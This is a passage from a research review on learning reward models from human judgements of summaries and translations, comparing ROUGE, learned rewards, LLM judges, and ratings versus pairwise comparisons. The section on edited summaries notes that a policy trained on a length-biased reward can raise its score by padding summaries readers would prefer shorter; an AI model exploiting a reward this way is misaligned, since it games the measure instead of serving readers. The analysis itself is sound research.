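ROUGE's agreement with people falls from about 57% to about 50%, which is chance, as the summariser improves. This is partly because the better model's summaries are closer in quality and so harder to compare. Labellers themselves agree on only about 60% of these pairs (±6 points). But the reward model still chooses the labeller's favourite 62% of the time, so the pairs contain detectable differences that ROUGE misses. This failure is especially harmful when training a summariser, because the differences between good summaries are what the policy has to learn from next.

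ROUGE is also a weak baseline. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the study didn't test existing metrics of semantic similarity or use existing collections of human preferences. The comparison therefore shows that a learned reward beats word overlap, but not by how much it would beat the best metrics of 2020.

### How close is the reward model to its ceiling?

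The news column tests transfer, because the reward model was trained only on Reddit data. The model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, and labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. This small gap does not by itself show that the model had little room to improve.

A model that agrees with labellers about as often as they agree with each other hasn't necessarily reached the ceiling. Suppose every pair has a majority favourite, and each labeller independently picks it 79% of the time. Two labellers then agree on $0.79^2 + 0.21^2$, or 67%, of pairs. But a model that always picks the favourite agrees with a labeller 79% of the time, so a score of 66.5% would be well short of the ceiling. If instead a third of the pairs are obvious to everyone and labellers choose at random on the rest, they again agree on 67% of pairs, but no model can do better than that.

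The real upper limit on agreement with human judgements lies between 67% and 79%. Matching the majority vote of several other labellers is a better test than matching one of them, and on the news pairs a labeller agreed with such a majority 74.5% of the time. That figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, but it suggests that the reward model could still improve.

On news, always choosing the longer summary (last row of the table) agrees with labellers 62.4% of the time, only four percentage points less than the reward model. This rule does much worse on the Reddit pairs, partly because Stiennon and colleagues kept the summary lengths within a narrow range.

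### Edited summaries and the pull of length

Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of summaries with known differences to test what a reward model responds to, since an agreement rate doesn't show this. In one test, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for example, the boyfriend is now complaining about his girlfriend. This changes few words but makes the meaning wrong. The larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. When they shuffled three sentences copied from the start of a post, it scored the correct order higher 76% of the time.

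In another test, labellers made small edits to improve a summary, and other people, who didn't know which version was the edited one, chose between the two. These readers preferred the edit 86% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 84% of the time. The totals hide a difference between two kinds of edit:

| Edit | Readers prefer the edit | Larger reward model scores it higher |
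|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

(These figures are from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 76.4% and 62.6% for the shorter edits.)

Readers also preferred the longer edits more often, perhaps because adding a missing fact usually improves a summary more than cutting a needless one. But their gap is 12 points, while the reward model's is 23. The model seems to have learned a real tendency in the labels and exaggerated it. A policy trained on this reward can score higher by adding words, even where a reader would prefer the shorter version.

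*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of a summary labellers favour. It used GPT-4 to tag the summaries in 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons with features such as "clear", "contains two made-up facts" or "very short". It then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the features, treating each feature of the chosen summary as having beaten each feature of the other one. Labellers most favoured summaries that serve the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice, followed by those that are clear and match its style. Containing several made-up facts hurt a summary most, and being very short also hurt. Being very long helped only moderately on Reddit, but it was among the strongest features on news.

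The method is crude, since a summary can win despite a feature as well as because of it. Short summaries also tend to leave out more, so their low rank may be due to coverage rather than length itself. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that the reward model learned to favour longer summaries from its labels.

The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, barely more than chance, while the smaller model did so 85% of the time. Size helped in another test. Most posts in the dataset concern relationships, and the people writing them often ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of posts from a part of Reddit meant for embarrassing stories. The smaller model scored the version with the needless question higher about two times in three, while the larger one usually scored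 the original higher.

### Why the two studies' numbers don't compare

The published figures can't show whether the reward model that learned from ratings was better than the one that learned from comparisons, because one study reports correlations and the other reports agreement rates.

Converting one into the other isn't difficult. If two sets of scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the share of pairs that they order the same way is

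$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Böhm and colleagues' best reward has a rank correlation of 0.505, which under this assumption corresponds to ordering 68% of pairs correctly. ROUGE-1 has a correlation of 0.290, which corresponds to 60%. The similarity between these percentages and the 71% and 58% in the first column of the Reddit results doesn't mean much.

For one thing, the correlations are with the average of five people's ratings, while the agreement rates are with one person. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that two crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries correlated at roughly 0.5 on another set of news summaries. If the correlation is 0.5 here too, a model's correlation with one worker is about 0.77 times its correlation with the average of five, and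 the 68% shrinks to 63%.

The pairs also differ. The five summaries of each news article came from five sources, including a human writer, so some were much better than others. In the Reddit results, both summaries came from the same model. The source of the summaries matters even within the Reddit results, where the same reward model's score falls from 71% to 62% when the summaries come from a different policy. The studies also used different raters and texts: one used crowd workers and news articles, and the other used trained labellers and Reddit posts. Finding out whether ratings or comparisons make better labels would require collecting both from the same people for the same summaries.

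### Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model on judgements of summaries, one can now use a general language model, usually called an LLM judge. The model is given the source text and a description of what makes a summary good, and is asked to score a summary or choose between several. This requires no labels for the summarisation task, although the model has already been trained on plenty of human feedback of other kinds.

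Hu and colleagues tried this in 2023 on their 5,000 Reddit comparisons. GPT-4 chose the labeller's favourite 73% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 66% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how sure the labeller had been:

| Labeller's confidence | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Possibly better | 61% |
| Likely better | 73% |
| Very likely better | 75% |
| Definitely better | 81% |

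GPT-4, with no training on these labels, predicted labellers' choices about as well as one labeller predicts another's. Changing the order of the two summaries in the prompt could change GPT-4's choice, which can't happen with a reward model because it scores each summary separately. Hu and colleagues tried six prompt layouts and kept the one that worked best.

Most recent tests use SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The two groups' ratings are available separately, which is rare and useful.

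Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model score all the summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings but at 0.04 with the crowd's, so the crowd's ratings alone would have made the model look like a worthless judge.

The crowd workers apparently weren't just careless, because a single worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' ratings didn't predict the crowd's any better than the judge did. Narayanan found that which system wrote the summary explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended on the article instead, so the workers seem to have responded consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

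The cause is unknown. The groups differed in procedure as well as in skill, because the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. The finding raises concerns about the ratings that Böhm and colleagues used, which also came from five crowd workers per summary and concern CNN/DailyMail articles. It doesn't show that those ratings had the same defect, and other readers later preferred the summaries produced by policies trained on them.

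Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with more judges in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They collected SummEval scores from 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They then estimated each summary's overall quality, adjusting for strict raters and for criteria on which high scores are rare. The estimates based on the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with those based on all eight human raters' scores. Dropping the smallest models raised this only to 0.41, but also dropping the crowd workers raised it to 0.69.

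Even at 0.69, which cases were hard for the models had little to do with which were hard for the experts. Cong and colleagues measured how far a summary's ratings on each criterion deviated from their statistical model's predictions. The rank correlation between these deviations for the larger models and for the experts was just 0.09. With all raters included, consistency was the hardest criterion for the models, with 75% of its cases in their harder half, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people (57%) than for the models (35%). A reader can therefore add most to an automatic judge by checking a summary for false statements.

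The judges still tend to score longer summaries higher, but this has a limited effect. Narayanan reports that the Qwen judge's scores track summary length. Removing the effect of length reduced the share of variation in its scores that depends on the system only from 40% to 37%.

### Does training on human judgements still help?

Two recent results suggest that training on labels is still useful, even when a prompted model does this well.

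Gehrmann tested several language models on SEAHORSE, a large multilingual collection of human judgements of summaries. The models received the same instructions as the human raters and judged whether the source supports what the summary says. On 7,793 summaries, the prompted models' answers correlated with the human ones at 0.42 to 0.50. These models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025. A much older and smaller model trained on SEAHORSE judgements reached 0.59.

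The trained model had an advantage because it could learn these raters' habits, including any unrelated to accuracy. The prompted models were also right about 70% to 74% of the time, close to the 73% at which two human raters agree. The 89% agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini is more worrying. They seem to rely on similar cues, so combining their votes wouldn't remove many of their errors.

The other result comes from *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026). Haldar, Cho and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score SummEval summaries. They recorded the models' internal activations just before each score, picked out a few dozen features that differ between good and bad summaries, and trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from those features. Böhm and colleagues used a similar method, training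 a small component on top of a frozen language model.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, trained classifier | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The numbers are Krippendorff's α against the median expert rating. The trained classifier usually agrees better with the experts, but Gemma's stated score agrees better on consistency.

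The negative values for fluency may arise because α also counts a difference in level as disagreement. If the experts give nearly every summary a 5 and the judge gives nearly every one a 3, α is low even if the order is reasonable. The judge may have scored fluency low here because the prompt asked for text without formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. A few labels are enough to correct an error of this sort, which wouldn't have been visible in a correlation.

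The classifier's lead may be slightly inflated because Haldar and colleagues split the summaries at random, so the same articles and the same 16 systems appear in both training and test data. The classifier could gain a little by recognising a system whose summaries usually get low ratings. Its improvement on prompting also required rated summaries for training, and the experiment used 1,280 of them.

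Comparisons with human annotators can also overstate how well a judge performs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for how well summaries cover their videos had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the average of three annotators, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.71 to 0.78. The judge's correlation is close to the human range, but the average of three people is easier to match than a single annotator. The judge would probably have had a lower correlation with individual annotators.

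Like ROUGE, automatic judges are more reliable when comparing summarisers' average quality. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human readers and LLM judges compared summaries by current models with human-written ones. Both rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source. The LLM judges also rated several models as equal to or slightly better than people on coherence and conciseness.

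## Do people rate or compare more reliably?

The published results for reward models don't settle whether ratings or comparisons make better labels, so it helps to look at the labels themselves. The belief that people are better at comparing than at scoring goes back to Thurstone in the 1920s. Researchers have tested it by checking people's answers against known correct answers, other people's answers, and their own earlier answers. Comparisons come out ahead in more of these tests than ratings do, but often by a small margin.

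### Seven experiments with crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. They randomly assigned each worker to either score single items or choose between two. In one experiment, workers either estimated how much of a box a circle filled or picked the larger of two circles.

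To make the answers comparable, the researchers turned the scores into choices. If a worker scored one circle at 30% and the next at 40%, that counted as choosing the second. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for them "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer version of the work, has revised figures for several tasks.

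| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2015 | Scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
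| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

Comparing produces lower error than rating in all seven tasks in the first version and in six of seven in the second. The largest gap, for distances, shrinks from 29 points in the first version to 3 in the second. Comparing helps most clearly with circles, where people can see the answer once the two are side by side. Judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is probably the task most like judging a summary, and the two formats are about equal there.

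In every task, the workers who compared also finished sooner than those who scored. For the circles, the median time was 98 seconds for comparing and 181 for scoring. For the taglines, it was 251 and 342. But these times are for whole tasks, not single answers. The scoring task had 25 circles, and a worker who saw the same circles in pairs may have made only 12 or 13 choices. In that case each choice took about 8 seconds and each score about 7, so comparing wasn't faster per answer.

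Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time and checked how well the resulting order matched the truth. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparisons did better than scores on spelling (0.28 against 0.13), piano notes (0.51 against 0.30) and distances (0.55 against 0.09). The distance result is doubtful, because a τ of 0.09 means that about 54% of pairs are in the right order, which fits the original error of 46% but is hard to reconcile with the revised 20%. When they measured the size of the errors instead of the order, scores did very slightly better on spelling.

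### Why a score needn't contain more information than a choice

One argument for collecting ratings, even when we want comparisons, is that ratings can be converted into comparisons but not the other way round. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about whatever the data measure, so comparisons would seem never to be better than ratings.

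The theorem applies here only if people compare two items by privately scoring both and reporting the higher one. Shah and colleagues argue from their error rates that people don't do this. If they are right, a comparison is a separate measurement with its own noise, and the theorem can't be used to determine whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable.

Suppose summary A is better than B by one point, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41, because it includes both errors, and A gets the higher score 76% of the time. If seeing the summaries together halves that standard deviation, people choosing between them directly pick A 92% of the time. A choice doesn't show how much better A is, and Shah and colleagues prove bounds on how low the noise must be to make up for this.

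### Agreement between people who judge translations

Nobody knows the true quality of a translation or a summary, so studies of these tasks usually measure agreement. The standard measure is Krippendorff's α,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers picked at random from all the data. For ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference.

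The generous and the strict rater from before (5, 4, 3 and 3, 2, 1) are always two points apart, so $D_o$, the average squared difference between their ratings, is 4. The average squared difference between two of the six ratings picked at random is also 4, so α is 0. Standardising each rater's scores raises it to 1. When people choose between two options that are equally popular overall, agreeing on 62% of pairs gives an α of 0.24.

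Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 students rate their 800 translations and 14 students compare them in 400 pairs. The two translations in a pair had similar lengths but differed as much as possible in their overlap with a reference translation. To measure self-consistency, the researchers repeated 200 of the translations in the rating task and 100 of the pairs in the comparison task.

| Krippendorff's α | Ratings | Comparisons |
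|---|---|---|
| Between people, all answers | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Between people, standardised | 0.282 | – |
| Between people, without the least self-consistent | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between people, without the most disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Same person, asked twice | 0.401 | 0.509 |

(The ratings in the third and fourth rows are standardised too.)

In the raw data, ratings and comparisons are almost equally reliable. Dropping inconsistent people makes the ratings much more reliable than standardising them does. A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons as evidence that the common belief that comparisons are more reliable is false for translation.

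That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The filter kept 8 of the 16 raters, using a cut-off of 0.49, and 5 of the 14 comparers, using a cut-off of 0.66. With so few people left and different cut-offs, the gap could easily come from which people remained. The overview also attributes the 0.39 to dropping disputed translations, but the original paper attributes it to dropping people.

People repeated their comparisons more reliably than their ratings, however, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. Suppose one translation has a grammar mistake and the other a slightly wrong word. A reader who cares more about grammar and one who cares more about wording will choose differently, but each will make the same choice again. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the pairs contained more such items.

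The students' comments fit this. Those who compared translations had trouble when the translations were similar, or similarly bad. Those who rated them found it hard to weigh different kinds of mistakes, and to score a long sentence with one serious error. On a scale where 10 means very easy, the comparers gave their task 5.7 on average and the raters gave theirs 4.8.

The two columns also aren't directly comparable. Raters can agree in their ratings because some source sentences are hard and all of their translations are poor. This doesn't raise agreement on comparisons, since both translations in a pair have the same source. Training a policy requires information about which output is better for a given input, so an equal α doesn't mean that the two kinds of label are equally useful for training.

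Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They reduced every answer to "A is better", "B is better" or "equal" before computing α, and the same three professional translators judged each translation in every format. In the first format, translators saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, from which the researchers computed a score. In the second, they chose the better of two translations. In the third, they marked errors with both translations in view.

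| Krippendorff's α | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing between two translations improved agreement by at most 0.02 over marking errors one translation at a time, but Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less. Marking errors side by side worked better than either method. One reason is that translators became more consistent about mistakes that appear in both translations. For Chinese, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together.

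This suggests that much of the benefit of comparing comes from seeing two texts at once, whether people then score each text or choose between them. It would be easy to show a reader two summaries together and ask for a score for each.

### Rating and ranking summaries

Two studies ran the same test on summaries, but with rankings instead of pairwise choices. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with five summaries each. Crowd workers either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked all five without ties. Each format had 60 workers, with three judging each summary. They assessed coherence in one experiment and repetition in another.

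*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways for crowd workers to judge whether summaries stay true to the article. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Workers either rated each of an article's four summaries from 1 to 5 or picked the best and the worst of the four. The second method, best–worst scaling, is efficient because the two answers settle five of the six pairs, as Kiritchenko (2017) points out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*.

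| What people judged | α, rating | α, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Ranking is more reliable than rating in three out of four comparisons, and clearly so for coherence. It is less reliable for repetition, where most ratings were a 7 because most summaries didn't repeat anything. Workers who had to rank five such summaries without ties were more or less guessing, and some of them complained about it.

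The ratings for factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail also bunched near the top, at 4 and 5, but ranking did better there. Tang and colleagues think the ranking task made workers look for small differences between summaries that they would otherwise have rated 5. So when most ratings are high, forcing a choice brings out differences that a reader can find, but adds noise if there are none. Picking only the best and the worst may also have been less arbitrary than ordering all five.

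All of these values of α are low, but they measure agreement on single summaries. Steen and Markert also split their judgements into two halves with no workers or articles in common, and computed each summariser's average score in each half. These averages correlated at 0.91 or more in both formats, so either format worked well for comparing summarisers. But a reward model has to learn from judgements of single summaries, where agreement is much worse.

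### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from a chat model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgements for each item and report that the ratings and comparisons implied different preferences in about 60% of cases.

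| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In most of the conflicts, one format gives a tie and the other a winner. Only 14% of pairs have opposite winners. Ties were common in the ratings because about 80% of answers scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7.

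Most of this conflict could be ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agreed on comparisons, giving half credit if only one side said "equal". By that rule, one person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The format may still matter somewhat, because pooled judgements should agree with each other more often than one person agrees with a pool.

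The workers' explanations are better evidence that the format changes what people look at. Bansal and colleagues collected these for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, and neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three comparers preferred the second answer, and one of them called the first "kind of boring". The raters gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, because the second was far too long and kept repeating the names. The raters checked each answer against the instruction, while the comparers looked for differences between the two answers.

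In another example, the raters explained why each answer was fine and gave them 6 and 7, while a comparer noticed that both were a bit unnatural and looked for the closer fit to the source text. Bansal and colleagues summarise the pattern differently in their abstract, writing that raters favour denser answers and comparers favour accurate ones. The fill-in-the-blank example shows the reverse, so their generalisation looks doubtful.

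In another format, annotators saw two answers together and rated both. The preferences implied by these ratings conflicted with those from the separate ratings 58% of the time. Ratings can evidently change a lot even when the scale stays the same, though here too part of the change may be noise.

### Strict raters and favourite parts of the scale

Besides being strict or generous, raters may favour one part of the scale, a tendency Kiritchenko calls scale region bias. To measure it, Tang and colleagues compared the ranges of scores two workers gave to the same set of summaries. The ranges overlapped by 67% on CNN/DailyMail and by 88% on XSum, where the summaries varied more in quality and workers used more of the scale.

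The simplest way to make ratings more reliable is to average them over several people. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions fit their images. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.65 on average, but the mean of all eight correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores. The drawback is that each label takes eight judgements.

Standardising is cheaper but, as noted earlier, can mistake a rater with poor summaries for a strict one. A Rasch model separates the two. Cong and colleagues used one for summaries, in the form

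$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } c+1)}{P(\text{rating } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of getting high scores on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. Suppose a lenient rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A rater whose strictness is higher by 1 will give it a 3 about 2.7 times as often as a 4. The model can tell strictness from poor summaries as long as the raters have enough summaries in common. It also doesn't assume that all steps on the scale are equal, which the regression loss does.

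In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the same kind of model to hate-speech ratings by nine language models. The language models differed from human raters in strictness and in how they used the scale, so automatic raters need this correction too.

Ignoring differences between raters can produce false findings. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good summarisers and analysed them with ordinary significance tests, which treat all judgements as independent. When three raters judged all the summaries, the tests showed a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend statistical models that allow raters to differ in how strict they are and which summariser they prefer.

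### Drift, top marks and order

A rater's standard can also change over time, which is called scale drift. Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to redo a total of 860 judgements after a week. On the five-point scale, the ratings moved by 0.92 points on average. Two random ratings would differ by 1.6 points on average if all five scores were equally common, and by less if most were 4s and 5s, so these workers were only moderately more consistent than random ratings would be.

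Standardising each person's ratings doesn't fix drift in their standards. If a rater's average rises from 3 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, subtracting the overall mean of 3.5 leaves the morning summaries half a point too low and the afternoon ones half a point too high. Subtracting a separate mean for each session works better if the summaries come in random order. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the rater judges both summaries together.

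Random order also limits how much drift in annotators' judgments distorts comparisons. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers as annoying or not. For one group of papers, one annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Because the order was random, the shift affected all kinds of papers alike, so comparisons between them suffered less than the absolute rates. The researchers checked for drift with hidden repeats, and one annotator gave the same label again on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends having annotators relabel a small fixed set of items at the start of every batch, so that researchers notice drift before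 it affects much of the data.

When most summaries get the top mark, the scale can't separate good summaries from very good ones. A finer scale helps. When Tang and colleagues moved from 5 points to 10, α rose from 0.04 to 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.22 to 0.30 on XSum. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of written forecasts, found that merging a five-point scale into three categories lowered the average correlation between raters from 0.33 to 0.26, and that merging it into two lowered the correlation to 0.15.

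Another option is to have people compare summaries and also say how large the difference is. Tang and colleagues added a three-point score for the gap between the best and the worst summary, and α for best–worst scaling rose from 0.16 to 0.29 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.25 to 0.31 on XSum. This was the most reliable of their four methods on both datasets. Where the summaries may be equal, as with repetition, the form should also allow a tie. The five-point comparison scale in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has "much better" and "better" for each side and a tie in the middle.

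The order in which people see summaries affects both ratings and comparisons. An average summary may look good after a terrible one, so each rater should see the summaries in a different random order. In a comparison, readers may favour whichever summary comes first. For model judges, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that position and length biases are more likely to appear in comparisons than in ratings.

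Researchers can counter position bias by showing each summary first in half of its comparisons. Suppose readers choose the first of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. Over both orders, each summary then wins 50% of the time. If one summary is better and would win 73% of the time without the bias, it wins 80% of the time when shown first and 64% when shown second, or 72% on average. The bias nearly cancels on average, but it still affects each label. If researchers record the order, they can estimate the advantage of being shown first and include it in the Bradley–Terry model as a constant.

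### What filtering out raters does to the labels

Dropping unreliable people raises agreement more than any of these corrections. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, kept only raters whose scores stayed close to the predictions of a Rasch model on all 11 aspects of writing. That left 12 of 80 raters, and α for accuracy of language rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Kreutzer and colleagues got nearly the same gain by dropping half of their raters.

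Some of that gain may involve losing real differences of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human feedback on language models and found that inconsistent annotators' answers lean in a particular direction, rather than only adding random noise. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering raters can therefore change which outputs the reward model learns to score higher, as well as how consistent people's preferences are.

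## Which labels train the better reward model?

The labels that people agree on more don't necessarily train the better reward model. The most direct test is to collect ratings and comparisons of the same outputs and train a reward model on each. Three groups have run this test, one in translation and two with chat assistants, but there seems to be no such study of summaries.

### A translation study that favours ratings

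Kreutzer and colleagues trained two reward models on their students' judgements of 800 translations. Both had the same network, which read the German sentence and its English translation. One used the regression loss on standardised, averaged ratings. The other used the Bradley–Terry loss, with the share of students who preferred each translation as its target.

A network trained on so few translations would overfit, so the researchers added 90,000 machine translations, nine for each of 10,000 other source sentences. They derived the labels for these from BLEU, computed against a reference translation. During training, four out of five examples came from this extra set.

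To test the models, Kreutzer and colleagues correlated the predicted rewards for 1,314 new translations with translation edit rate (TER), which measures how many edits it takes to turn a translation into the reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so the correlations are negative. The table gives their absolute values.

| Source of the labels | Ratings, regression loss | Comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss |
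|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.219 | 0.131 |
| The most self-consistent students | 0.234 | 0.126 |
| Simulated from BLEU scores | 0.257 | 0.131 |

They then used the reward models to train a translation system that initially scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. The reward learned from ratings raised the score to 28.1, and the reward learned from comparisons raised it to 27.8. The results hardly varied between random seeds. Both gains are small next to the roughly 7 points the system gained from training on real reference translations. Dropping the inconsistent students slightly improved the correlation for ratings but didn't improve the translations.

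Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier to learn from. But the regression model won by an even wider margin in the last row of the table, where the researchers derived both the "ratings" and the "comparisons" from the same BLEU scores instead of collecting them from people. So its advantage probably doesn't come mainly from students rating better than they compare.

One possible cause is the way Kreutzer and colleagues converted BLEU scores into simulated preferences, which they suspect weakened the preferences. They applied the logistic function to the difference between two scores, each between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.4 and 0.3 then give a preference of only 52.5% for the better translation, and even scores of 1 and 0 give just 73%. A model learns little from targets so close to 50%.

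The test may also have favoured ratings because it pooled translations of different sentences. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change if a constant is added to the rewards for all translations of one sentence, and this constant can differ between sentences. A model trained with this loss could therefore order the translations of each sentence perfectly and still correlate poorly with TER over the whole set. The same constants could have interfered with training the translation system, because the researchers subtracted a running average of all rewards instead of a separate baseline for each sentence.

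The amount of data also differed. The published statistics suggest that every student answered every item. If so, there were 16,000 ratings (16 students each rating 1,000 items, including repeats) and 7,000 comparisons (14 students each comparing 500 pairs).

A bigger limitation is that nobody read the final translations. Kreutzer and colleagues evaluated them with BLEU and two other automatic metrics that compare a translation with a reference. Most of the reward models' training examples were for predicting BLEU, so a higher BLEU score is weak evidence that readers would prefer the result. Kreutzer and colleagues also didn't report results for a reward model trained on the extra data alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.1 points came from the students.

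### Ratings and comparisons of the same chat responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe their experiment in *HelpSteer2-Preference* as the first to compare reward models trained on ratings and on pairwise comparisons using properly matched data. They set three conditions: both models should learn from the same prompts and responses, each should learn from labels that people gave in the format it uses, and the labels should be good enough for a difference to show. Preferences converted from ratings fail the second condition, and in the team's early experiments they produced mediocre reward models.

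Their annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar preferences. It dropped the pair if even these three differed widely or if their average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

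Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of label were similar. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings and comparisons conflicted in about 60% of cases. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues had the same people give both labels in one sitting, with both responses in view. In their data, comparisons added the most where the ratings tied. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs.

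The team then trained reward models, each from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested these on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher. The overall score is the average over four categories.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
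| Helpfulness ratings, regression loss | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
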